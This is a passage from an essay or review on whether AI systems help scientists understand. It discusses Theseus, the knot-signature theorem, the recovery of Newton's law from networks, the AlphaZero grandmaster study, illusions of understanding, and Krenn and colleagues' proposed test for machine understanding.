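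Of these cases, Theseus is the best evidence that an algorithm designed to help scientists understand can do so. But the physicists who built it also judged how easy its solutions were to understand. The method also needed a notation suited to the subject, which the group had partly because of Melvin's outlier. Soon after they understood path identity, they realised that graph theory describes it efficiently.

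Theseus uses no training data, and people read its solutions rather than the inside of a trained network, so it isn't a microscope in Olah's sense either.

### From a network's sensitivities to a theorem about knots

In the knot case, the researchers examined a trained network, though only lightly. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric. For example, the space around many knots has a natural curved geometry with a definite volume.

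The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby suspected that the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots were related but did not know how. In work published in 2021, they worked with Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind to train a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic invariant, from its geometric invariants. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, far more often than chance, so the geometry evidently carried information about the signature.

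The team then calculated how much the network's output changed when each input changed slightly, and three inputs stood out. Saliency maps use the same idea and can be misleading, but this result was easy to check. The team trained a new network on those three inputs alone, and it did almost as well as the first.

All three numbers describe the geometry very close to the knot. One is the length λ of a step that runs along the knot, and the other two are the parts of a complex number μ that describes a step around it. Juhász and Lackenby combined them into a single quantity, the natural slope:

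slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ)

where Re means the real part. They conjectured that the slope is roughly twice the signature, with an error that the knot's volume limits. Then they found counterexamples. The theorem that they eventually proved includes a correction:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)^−3

Here σ is the signature, *c* is a constant and inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. The theorem allows a much larger error for such knots.

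The network narrowed a long list of invariants to three. It did not contain the slope as a named quantity, and it did not supply the conjecture or the proof. The relation between slope and signature was new, and mathematicians can use it without the network. For a knot with a slope of about 20 and a modest volume, they would expect a signature near 10.

### Newton's law from the positions of planets

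In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues extracted an equation from a neural network. Their data were the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals. They trained the network on 30 years of data and tested it on the next three.

The graph network represents each body as a dot and each pair of bodies as a line. For each of the 465 pairs, the same small network takes the distance and direction between the bodies, and an adjustable number for each body, and returns a vector. The program adds up the vectors for each body and divides the total by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the small network and the numbers together until the accelerations match the data.

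In this design the arrows almost have to be forces, and the numbers masses. Dividing force by mass to get acceleration is Newton's second law. The team also imposed his third law by making the arrows on the two bodies in a pair equal and opposite. The network received only relative positions, so the result could not depend on where the solar system was, and it learned from random rotations of the data that direction did not matter either. It still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

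The trained network predicted each body's next acceleration with an error of about 0.2 per cent. But when the researchers used it to calculate whole orbits step by step, the planets drifted off course after several months.

The team then detached the small network and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that matches a set of inputs and outputs. The search program could combine quantities by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it favoured formulas that gained a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity. Out of more than one hundred million candidates, the best was

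**F** = −*G* *M*₁*M*₂ **r** / *r*³

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and *r* is its length. Because the arrow itself has length *r*, the force falls with the square of the distance, as Newton's law says.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the small network it came from. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. Some masses remained hard to estimate, including those of Mercury and Venus. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move, so a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration. It shows up only in the planet's effect on other bodies, and Mercury and Venus have no moons on which to measure that effect.

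Reading the network has a clear advantage here because the formula also works for galaxies, whereas the network is accurate only in conditions like those in its training data. But people had already understood the law for more than three centuries. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have succeeded without the physics they built in, and that their choice of coordinates helped. A network without such constraints can predict orbits and still not learn the force law.

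The data were also generated partly with the law of gravitation that the network recovered from them. They came from NASA's HORIZONS system, whose positions are mostly calculated. Astronomers do not observe every large moon of Neptune twice an hour for 30 years, so they fit equations of motion, including gravity, to the observations they have and compute the positions in between.

### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

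Krenn and colleagues hoped to extract unknown concepts from trained models. Biology is an obvious place to look for them, because genome and protein models learn from sequences that people cannot simply read. In 2025, Goodfire and the Arc Institute looked inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. They found features that correspond to parts of genes and to virus DNA in bacterial genomes, both of which biologists already knew about.

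Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a stronger candidate in January 2026. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on such fragments and used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. When the researchers examined what the model relied on, they found that much of the signal came from the lengths of the fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to look for tumours, but the companies presented the lengths as a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's.

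Biologists can reason about fragment length, unlike a score from a black box. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools, so a typical fragment in the blood is about 167 letters long. A change in the lengths could reflect which cells are dying or how their DNA breaks down.

The team built a much simpler classifier from the fragment lengths and reported that it also worked on an independent group of patients. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of Pleiades or of the first set of patients, and means doctors could in principle use the marker without Pleiades.

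It doesn't show why the lengths differ. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA, so a difference in how clinics handle samples could look like a difference between patients. Testing a second group of patients would expose the mistake only if their samples had not been mishandled in the same way. Even if the marker is real, it may be a consequence of the disease and reveal little about its cause.

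This is still the closest of these cases to what Olah proposed, because people learned something about patients by examining a trained predictor. They found a new connection between a familiar quantity and a familiar disease, which is useful but much less than a new concept or an explanation of Alzheimer's.

### Models that people can read from the start

Another approach is to have AI write a model that people can read, so that nobody has to inspect a network to find out what it has learned. In *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) describe a three-step programme of constraining, building and interpreting models. Their models are mechanistic, meaning they represent the processes thought to produce the data.

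In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), including Macke and Gedon, present a method called ModelSMC. A large language model reads a description of the problem and writes several candidate simulations in ordinary computer code. ModelSMC runs each simulation with many different settings and estimates how probable the real measurements would be if that simulation were correct. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be used in the next round, in which the language model revises the code based on how earlier versions performed. After several rounds, researchers have a collection of programs, each with a weight.

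In one test, the team took an existing simulation of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced its formula for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC then had to find a new formula using data from only five measurement times under each of four diets. In every run, nearly all the weight went to formulas that closely resembled the original. However, the simulation's makers had fitted the original formula to data, so the match does not establish how the hormone works.

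The second test started from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic account of how charged particles passing through channels in a nerve cell's membrane produce electrical signals. The team used ModelSMC to look for additional channels that would help the model match ten real recordings. The best candidates added slow potassium currents or a persistent sodium current, but several combinations worked about equally well. A rival method fitted the recordings better when each model used its best settings, while ModelSMC did better when the score averaged over all plausible settings.

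A collection of models partly addresses McCormick's worry that many mechanisms can fit the same data, which McCormick considers especially dangerous when language models supply the explanations. If three kinds of channel explain the recordings equally well, researchers can see that and design an experiment to tell them apart. But ModelSMC can compare only the mechanisms that the language model proposes. In a check without a language model, it reliably picked the right model from a list of 20, but scientists aren't given such a list.

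ModelSMC's weights are better suited to ranking models than to estimating how likely each one is to be true. Suppose one model fits each of 20 independent measurements 1.2 times as well as another. Multiplying the evidence together would favour the first model by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. ModelSMC uses a kind of average instead to keep the numbers stable, so the ratio of the two weights in a single round is only 1.2 to 1.

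Opacity is less of a problem with this approach than with microscope AI, because researchers can read and test a proposed kidney mechanism without knowing how the language model came up with it. It is harder to tell whether a mechanism is new. The extra nerve-cell channels are all of types that biologists already know, and language models train on a great deal of scientific text. Wahl and colleagues say that whether such systems find new mechanisms depends on the application, the data and the assumptions.

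People also don't necessarily understand code just because they can read it. These programs can be hundreds of lines long. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, an article about AI coding in theoretical neuroscience, warns that the struggle to turn an idea into equations and then into code is "a form of disciplined thinking", and that trainees in particular may lose it. A neuroscientist who has added a potassium channel by hand and watched three versions fail probably knows things about the model that someone reading the finished code does not.

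### Selection, comparison and known answers

These cases show that people can learn from a computer's results, but not how often they do, because scientists tend to write up the designs that taught them something. One of Melvin's 21 structures led to the idea of path identity. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022), which introduces an open-source successor to Theseus, presents 100 designs, but they may not all contain a new concept. Krenn and Champion did discuss the gravitational wave detectors they could not explain, but most groups have little reason to publish outputs they never understood.

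Reported successes also tend to come from subjects where results are easy to check. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that a program in mathematics can often check a candidate solution almost immediately after producing it, while a biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

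None of the reports has a comparison group either. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review of the knot work that deep learning played only a small part and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. That seems plausible for a relation that depends on three numbers, though the mathematicians had not found it that way. To settle the matter, someone would have to give similar mathematicians the same data without the network and see whether they found the relation. For path identity there is a rough comparison. The 1991 technique had been in print for a quarter of a century without anyone applying it to this problem, which suggests that physicists would not soon have thought of it on their own, although few may have been looking.

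It can also be hard to tell whether a model discovered an answer or already had it, especially with language models. Lemos and colleagues could list the physics they had built in, but it is much harder to list everything a language model has read or been told by its users. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* covered a dispute over Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had independently made a biological discovery. An expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. A laboratory can test whether such a finding is correct, but finding out whose idea it was would require a record of what the model had already seen.

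## Experiments on what models learn and what people learn from them

Case reports begin with a success and work backwards. In an experiment, researchers can train a network on data from a known law and check whether it has learned the law. They can also measure what experts can do before and after a machine shows them something new.

### A network that predicts orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them. The team chose planetary motion because scientists could predict it before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains why apples fall.

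The researchers used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and gave it 109 million adjustable numbers. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote out each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, either a week or six months apart. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens, much like two words. The network learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

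The model predicted new systems very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalised from a few examples of a new task. They call the test an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another.

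The simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. Each input is a string of moves, and the walker always starts at the first position. The strings "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both leave the walker at the second position. The researchers first train a network to predict legal moves. They then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network by training it a little further on some labelled strings. If the network keeps track of where the walker is, it should give new strings the same label whenever they end at the same position. Over many random labellings, it should also treat different positions differently.

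A transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored only 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. One reason may be that predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the exact position, since the same moves are legal at all three middle positions. The result was similar for the board game Othello. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had learned enough about the board for its original task of predicting legal moves.

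For orbits, the equivalent of the walker's position is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next. The researchers fine-tuned the orbit network separately on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of those quantities. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

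### The force law that came out

In Newton's law of gravity, the force is proportional to both masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and falls with the square of the distance *r* between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The team fine-tuned the network to output the size of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems. Then they applied symbolic regression, the kind of formula search that Lemos and colleagues had used to recover Newton's law, to the network's answers. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 points and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

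*F* ∝ (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂)

and another was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on systems of two bodies with similar masses, in case that was easier. This time the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁ / *e*^*r*.

The table shows what these formulas imply if the force at distance 1 is set to 100, with *m*₂ equal to 1 in the first formula.

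| Distance | Newton's law | First formula | Second formula | Two-body formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 126 | 100 | 37 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 30 | 100 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

Under the first formula, a star pulls equally hard on a planet at distances 1 and 10, and harder at distance 2. The two-body formula stays fairly close to Newton's law out to distance 4, but at distance 10 it gives a force about 80 times too weak. It also leaves out one of the masses.

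These formulas probably do not describe what the network calculates. The search could use only a few operations, including sines and cosines, and it returns its best formula even when the answers follow no simple rule. The fact that the five samples gave five different results is more informative than the formulas themselves. As a check, the team ran the same search on a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law all five times. So the method works when a model is given the right quantities, but the network had to work them out from a list of positions.

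### Objections and reruns from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the problem to the division of each axis into 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the bins are unrelated symbols to the network, and nothing indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found that its map of positions was still rough, with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit had broken up into four fuzzy clouds. The network needs accurate distances to compute the force, and it could not get them directly from this map, although it might store them in some less obvious way.

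Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding small random errors to the inputs so that the networks learned to recover from mistakes. A network that could use 100 past positions predicted well, but apparently by using the geometry of the orbit. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When they limited the network to two past positions, they could read the force better than the ellipse, and the R² for the force rose to 0.999.

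A short calculation shows why the limit matters. Two positions are enough to continue a planet's path in a straight line, and gravity then bends the path towards the star:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

In this simulation's units, with a time step of 0.2, the last term is 0.04 for a planet at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. A network given only two positions has to work out this term, so in effect it has to compute the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it. The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions, because its method was less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not favor Newton's approach.

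Liu and colleagues call the ellipse-fitting network Keplerian, but Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that Kepler was looking for causes too and presented his work as "celestial physics". They argue that the difference between fitting data and looking for causes matters for science because, when observations contradict an explicit theory, people can ask which of its assumptions is wrong, whereas they can only retrain a black-box predictor.

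The two-position result doesn't show that a network can discover gravity unaided. Every simulated planet orbited the same fixed star, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. The researchers chose two positions because they knew Newton's law has that form. They also acknowledge that they could find the force inside the network only because they knew to look for it.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes a network, so using it as a test may destroy what the test is supposed to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning disrupted the deeper layers. The network lost information about speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and came to rely on mass, which stays constant.

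To avoid this, they left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe, a weighted sum of its activations, to read off physical quantities. On systems outside the range of the training data, the probe recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In a supernova simulation, networks that had predicted the explosion poorly could still appear to contain its physics after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning had taught them the answers.

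The two replies are harder to reconcile than they seem. A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an R² of about 0.81, and Liu and colleagues treat even an R² of 0.9 as only a partial grasp of the force. The tests also measure different things. A linear probe shows that the network contains information about the force, but, as Vafa and colleagues had already objected, the network may not use it. Fine-tuning tests whether the network can readily apply what it has learned to a new task, which is closer to what de Regt and Dieks ask of scientists. The orbit result from Vafa and colleagues still shows that this network did not adapt well to problems about force, but after the 2026 work it is no longer good evidence that the network contained nothing like a force to begin with.

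A third group tried to make the physics useful to the network. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit-predicting transformers to output physical quantities as well as positions. Adding angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts. But a network that output physical quantities more accurately did not always predict better over long periods.

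They got clearer gains by putting the physics into the prediction. In one test, a standard network predicted a pendulum's motion from two images, using only the features it had learned. A second network read the starting angle and speed from the same images, then calculated the rest of the swing with partly learned equations of motion. Over 20 seconds, the typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the first network and 13 degrees for the second.

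*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a study of networks that generate video, adds that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law". Researchers therefore can't tell from the accuracy of a network's predictions whether it has learned a law.

Language models can instead reason about the problem in words and equations. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 the positions of planets and a few force values, without telling them that the values were forces. The models mostly did badly at filling in the rest. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents experiment on simulated worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 could choose its own experiments. After 16 rounds it wrote down a law in which doubling the distance halves the force, rather than forcing the data into Newton's formula for gravity in our world. In its notes, it identified the law as the natural form of gravity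 in two dimensions, so it had probably recognised a law from physics rather than invented one.

### Finding chess ideas that people do not have

The law of gravity was a convenient test because people already knew it. To see whether people can learn something new from a network, researchers need a network that is better than any expert, such as a chess program.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studies AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search to examine how the game might continue.

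They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and judged to be worse. They looked for a pattern in the network's activations that was stronger along the chosen line. In mathematical terms, they wanted the vector *v* that solves

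minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the sizes of *v*'s entries, tends to leave a vector with few nonzero entries. Suppose that at one step the activations are (2, 5, 1) on the better line and (2, 3, 4) on the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) passes, because it gives 5 on the better line and 3 on the worse, while (0, 0, 1) fails. Each further step and each further line rules out more candidates. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

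This produced many vectors, most of which were of little use. Schut and colleagues first tested whether the concept each vector represented could be taught. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a second pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

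The next filter was for novelty. The researchers kept a vector only if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

This is a reasonable way to search for new ideas, but it can't guarantee that they are new. Games record what grandmasters played, and a player may know an idea without using it in a game. The comparison also uses only AlphaZero's way of representing positions.

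### Testing the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. In the first phase, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase and never named or explained the concepts.

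| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last figure may be a misprint, because Schut and colleagues report an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. Either way, the four players' combined correct answers rose from 13 to 24, from a quarter of the puzzles to a little under half.

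All four players improved overall. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be chance, but that standard error looks too small. With results this varied, it must be at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain could still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

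The larger problem is that no grandmasters took the second test without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or after seeing lines for unrelated concepts. The players might have learned the particular ideas, or they might have learned that the obvious move in this experiment is usually wrong and started looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. The puzzles in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, which matters when each test has only about four per concept.

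The artificial pupils did have a comparison group, which trained on random positions. Pupils that trained on one concept improved more than this group on that concept, but they also improved more on random positions. So even here, some of what the concept examples taught was probably good chess in general. A fairer test for people would give half the grandmasters examples of one concept and half examples of another, then test everyone on both. Recruiting enough players of this strength would be hard, and Schut and colleagues present their study only as a proof of concept.

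### Does better play show understanding?

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This takes White an extra move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

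A player who learned this idea would know the move, why the detour works, and when it would not. Encouragingly, the grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle went from solving none of four puzzles on it to solving two of four. Choosing the right plan in a new position without calculating every line is close to de Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility.

However, a player's score depends only on whether they chose the same move as AlphaZero. A player could find the move for a bad reason, or see the idea and reject it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the work by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports examples of the latter, in which players mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

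The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. Discussing another puzzle, one grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move stopped a black knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn push that was "not natural". The player could explain the position, though only after seeing AlphaZero's line. Nobody asked the players what the puzzles for a concept had in common. Schut and colleagues' own description of the concept is vague, and they warn that it may not capture the concept's full depth. The experiment could have tested understanding more directly by moving one pawn in some puzzles so that the plan no longer worked, and seeing whether the players noticed.

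The lack of a description matters for microscope AI, which seems to need human concepts that can express what a network has learned. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching with examples, much as chess coaches do. Some evidence suggests that such concepts may be hard to put into words. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers might instead discard information that is no longer useful for choosing a move.

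Teaching by example would also be riskier in science than in chess. In chess, the rules define the whole subject, so a plan that wins against every reply is good wherever it came from, and there is no link uncertainty of the kind that affects a model of disease. A doctor who learned from examples to recognize the patterns a network detects in patients' records might also learn the network's mistakes, and could not find them by checking against the rules of a game.

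### Feeling that one understands

Schut and colleagues did not ask the grandmasters how well they thought they understood the concepts, so the experiment can't show whether the grandmasters' confidence grew faster than their skill. Psychologists have long known that confidence doesn't always match skill. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

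People easily mistake knowledge available to them for their own. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI could produce this illusion in scientists, along with two others. A biologist who can get any protein's shape from a program within minutes may come to feel they understand how proteins fold.

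They call the second an illusion of exploratory breadth. Scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those their AI tools can test. For example, if a network works from hospital records, researchers may stop considering explanations that involve diet because the records don't mention food. The third is an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists think a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects the people who built it and the data they used. Sullivan's mole classifier, trained mainly on pictures of white people, could encourage this illusion.

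Messeri and Crockett argue from earlier research about people and institutions. They give good reasons to expect these illusions in laboratories, but they don't measure how common the illusions are there. An illusion of breadth would be especially hard to measure, because researchers would have to know which hypotheses nobody thought of.

The closest controlled evidence on depth comes from schools. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics problems in class. Some had only their usual materials, some could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some could use a version instructed to give hints rather than answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

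With the ordinary chatbot, students did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, though they did not think they had learned less. Students with the version that gave hints did 127 per cent better during practice and about the same as the control group in the exam, but believed they had done better.

This experiment had a control group, so it can show that the chatbot caused the difference, which the chess study could not do. It also compared what students believed with what they could do. But a school mathematics exam tests whether students can solve familiar kinds of problems, which they can do without being able to explain why the method works. The students also had little reason to check the chatbot's answers, and scientists have more because they put their names to their results.

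Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, asked 246 adults to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The study measured how well participants could judge their answers, not whether they understood them, and compared their scores with those of earlier test-takers rather than a randomly chosen group. Still, technical knowledge did not protect participants from overconfidence, so scientists can't assume that their own knowledge will protect them.

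Neither study tested whether scientists can learn a new idea from a model. To test this, researchers could combine the two designs. One group of scientists would see a model's predictions, another would see an explanation drawn from the model, and a third would work from the data alone. Everyone would rate their understanding, then predict the results of new experiments, including some where the explanation should fail. If the scientists who saw the explanation rated their understanding higher than those who had only the data, but predicted no better, the explanation would have given them only the feeling of understanding.

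## Criteria and tests for understanding by the machine itself

An experiment that asks scientists to predict new results can show whether they understand an idea or only feel that they do, and a similar test might work for a machine. Nobody can observe understanding directly in either, so people have to judge it by what the scientist or machine can do.

### Two conditions and a test

Krenn and colleagues knew of no agent of understanding in 2022, but they described how scientists might recognise one. They thought that either of the following would be enough:

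- The machine can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory qualitatively, without exact computation, and use them in a new context.
- The machine can "transfer its understanding to a human expert".

The condition about consequences applies de Regt and Dieks's criterion to machines. The condition about teaching reflects how scientists check whether a colleague has understood something new, by having the colleague explain it to them. Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that met neither might still understand.

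Krenn and colleagues argue that a machine must work with a theory to understand. Their example is the interference effect that physicists found in one of Theseus's graphs. Even if Theseus itself could have reused the effect, they write, it would not be clear that Theseus understood it, because Theseus would still have to explain the effect in terms of quantum physics.

In their test, a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish between the quality of their explanations across a range of contexts and non-trivial questions, the teacher understands the theory. After a lesson on the kinetic theory of gases, for example, the referee might ask why a balloon shrinks in a freezer, or what would happen to the pressure in a vessel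 if the molecules began to stick together in pairs.

For the understanding to be new, the idea must also be new to somebody, whether one scientist, a field or the whole of science. Krenn and colleagues therefore think an agent of understanding needs access to the knowledge of a field to judge whether its insight is new.

### Everything a computer does is computation

De Regt and Dieks's criterion for understanding includes the phrase "without performing exact calculations", but everything a computer does is a calculation. Krenn and Champion concede that this phrase makes the criterion difficult to use directly for AI.

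A good reply is that the phrase refers to calculations within the theory, not to the inner workings of whoever uses it. A physicist's nerve cells also follow exact physical laws, but nobody says that the cells are calculating the pressure. Suppose a star became four times as heavy and a planet stayed in an orbit of the same size. One program might find the new length of the planet's year by simulating its orbit in thousands of small steps. Another might use the fact that the period is proportional to 1/√*M*, where *M* is the star's mass, and answer that the year would be half as long. Both programs compute, but only the second uses a consequence of the theory to avoid the full calculation. Researchers could test for this ability by limiting a machine's computing time or taking away its calculating tools.

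A quick answer is not enough to show understanding, though. The imaginary network that gives the pressure of any gas also avoids the full calculation, because it has been trained to approximate the result quickly. Krenn and colleagues exclude such simple networks because they think understanding takes "more than mere calculation". The machine also has to connect its answer to the theory, for instance by explaining that a heavier star pulls harder, so the planet must move faster to stay in the same orbit. A language model could write that explanation without having used it to reach the answer. Referees can partly guard against this by changing the conditions and checking that the answer and the explanation change together.

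### Teaching without understanding

A good textbook transfers understanding to readers but understands nothing itself. The condition about teaching excludes textbooks only through the word "its", which assumes the teacher already has the understanding the condition is supposed to reveal.

The full test is better because the referee also questions the teacher, and a textbook cannot answer a question that its author did not foresee. Some of the doubt returns with a chatbot that has learned from thousands of textbooks, because it can answer many such questions. Even when an idea is new and no book contains the explanation, the doubt remains unless the machine supplies the explanation and defends it under questioning. Theseus gave physicists new understanding, but they worked out the explanation themselves.

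People can also talk well about subjects that they cannot practise. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. In a 2006 experiment he answered written questions about their field, and physicists who read the answers could not reliably tell his from a fellow physicist's. Collins could not have designed a detector, but he knew a great deal about why physicists design them as they do, so whether the result counts against such tests depends on whether one thinks he understood the field.

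Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, find further problems with the test. A teacher who understands well may fail because the student is a bad learner, and a teacher and student who are equally wrong may pass because the referee only compares them with each other. The test also doesn't specify how many contexts the referee should try or what makes one explanation better than another, so different referees could reach different verdicts.

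The risk that the machine and the student are both wrong matters most for science. A machine trained on the hospital records could teach a student that asthma protects people with pneumonia, and both could then explain fluently why patients with the two conditions may go home. A referee who knew about intensive care could expose the mistake, but the test requires the referee to judge only whether the two explanations differ in quality. Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the explanation is true, since some philosophers think that false theories can provide real understanding. Leaving truth aside is defensible for an idealised theory of gases, but much less so for advice about patients.

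### Too many ideas and too few students

Even a well-designed version of the test would be slow, and Krenn and Champion concede that it does not scale. If each lesson took ten hours of a student's time and five of a referee's, testing 1,000 ideas would take 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

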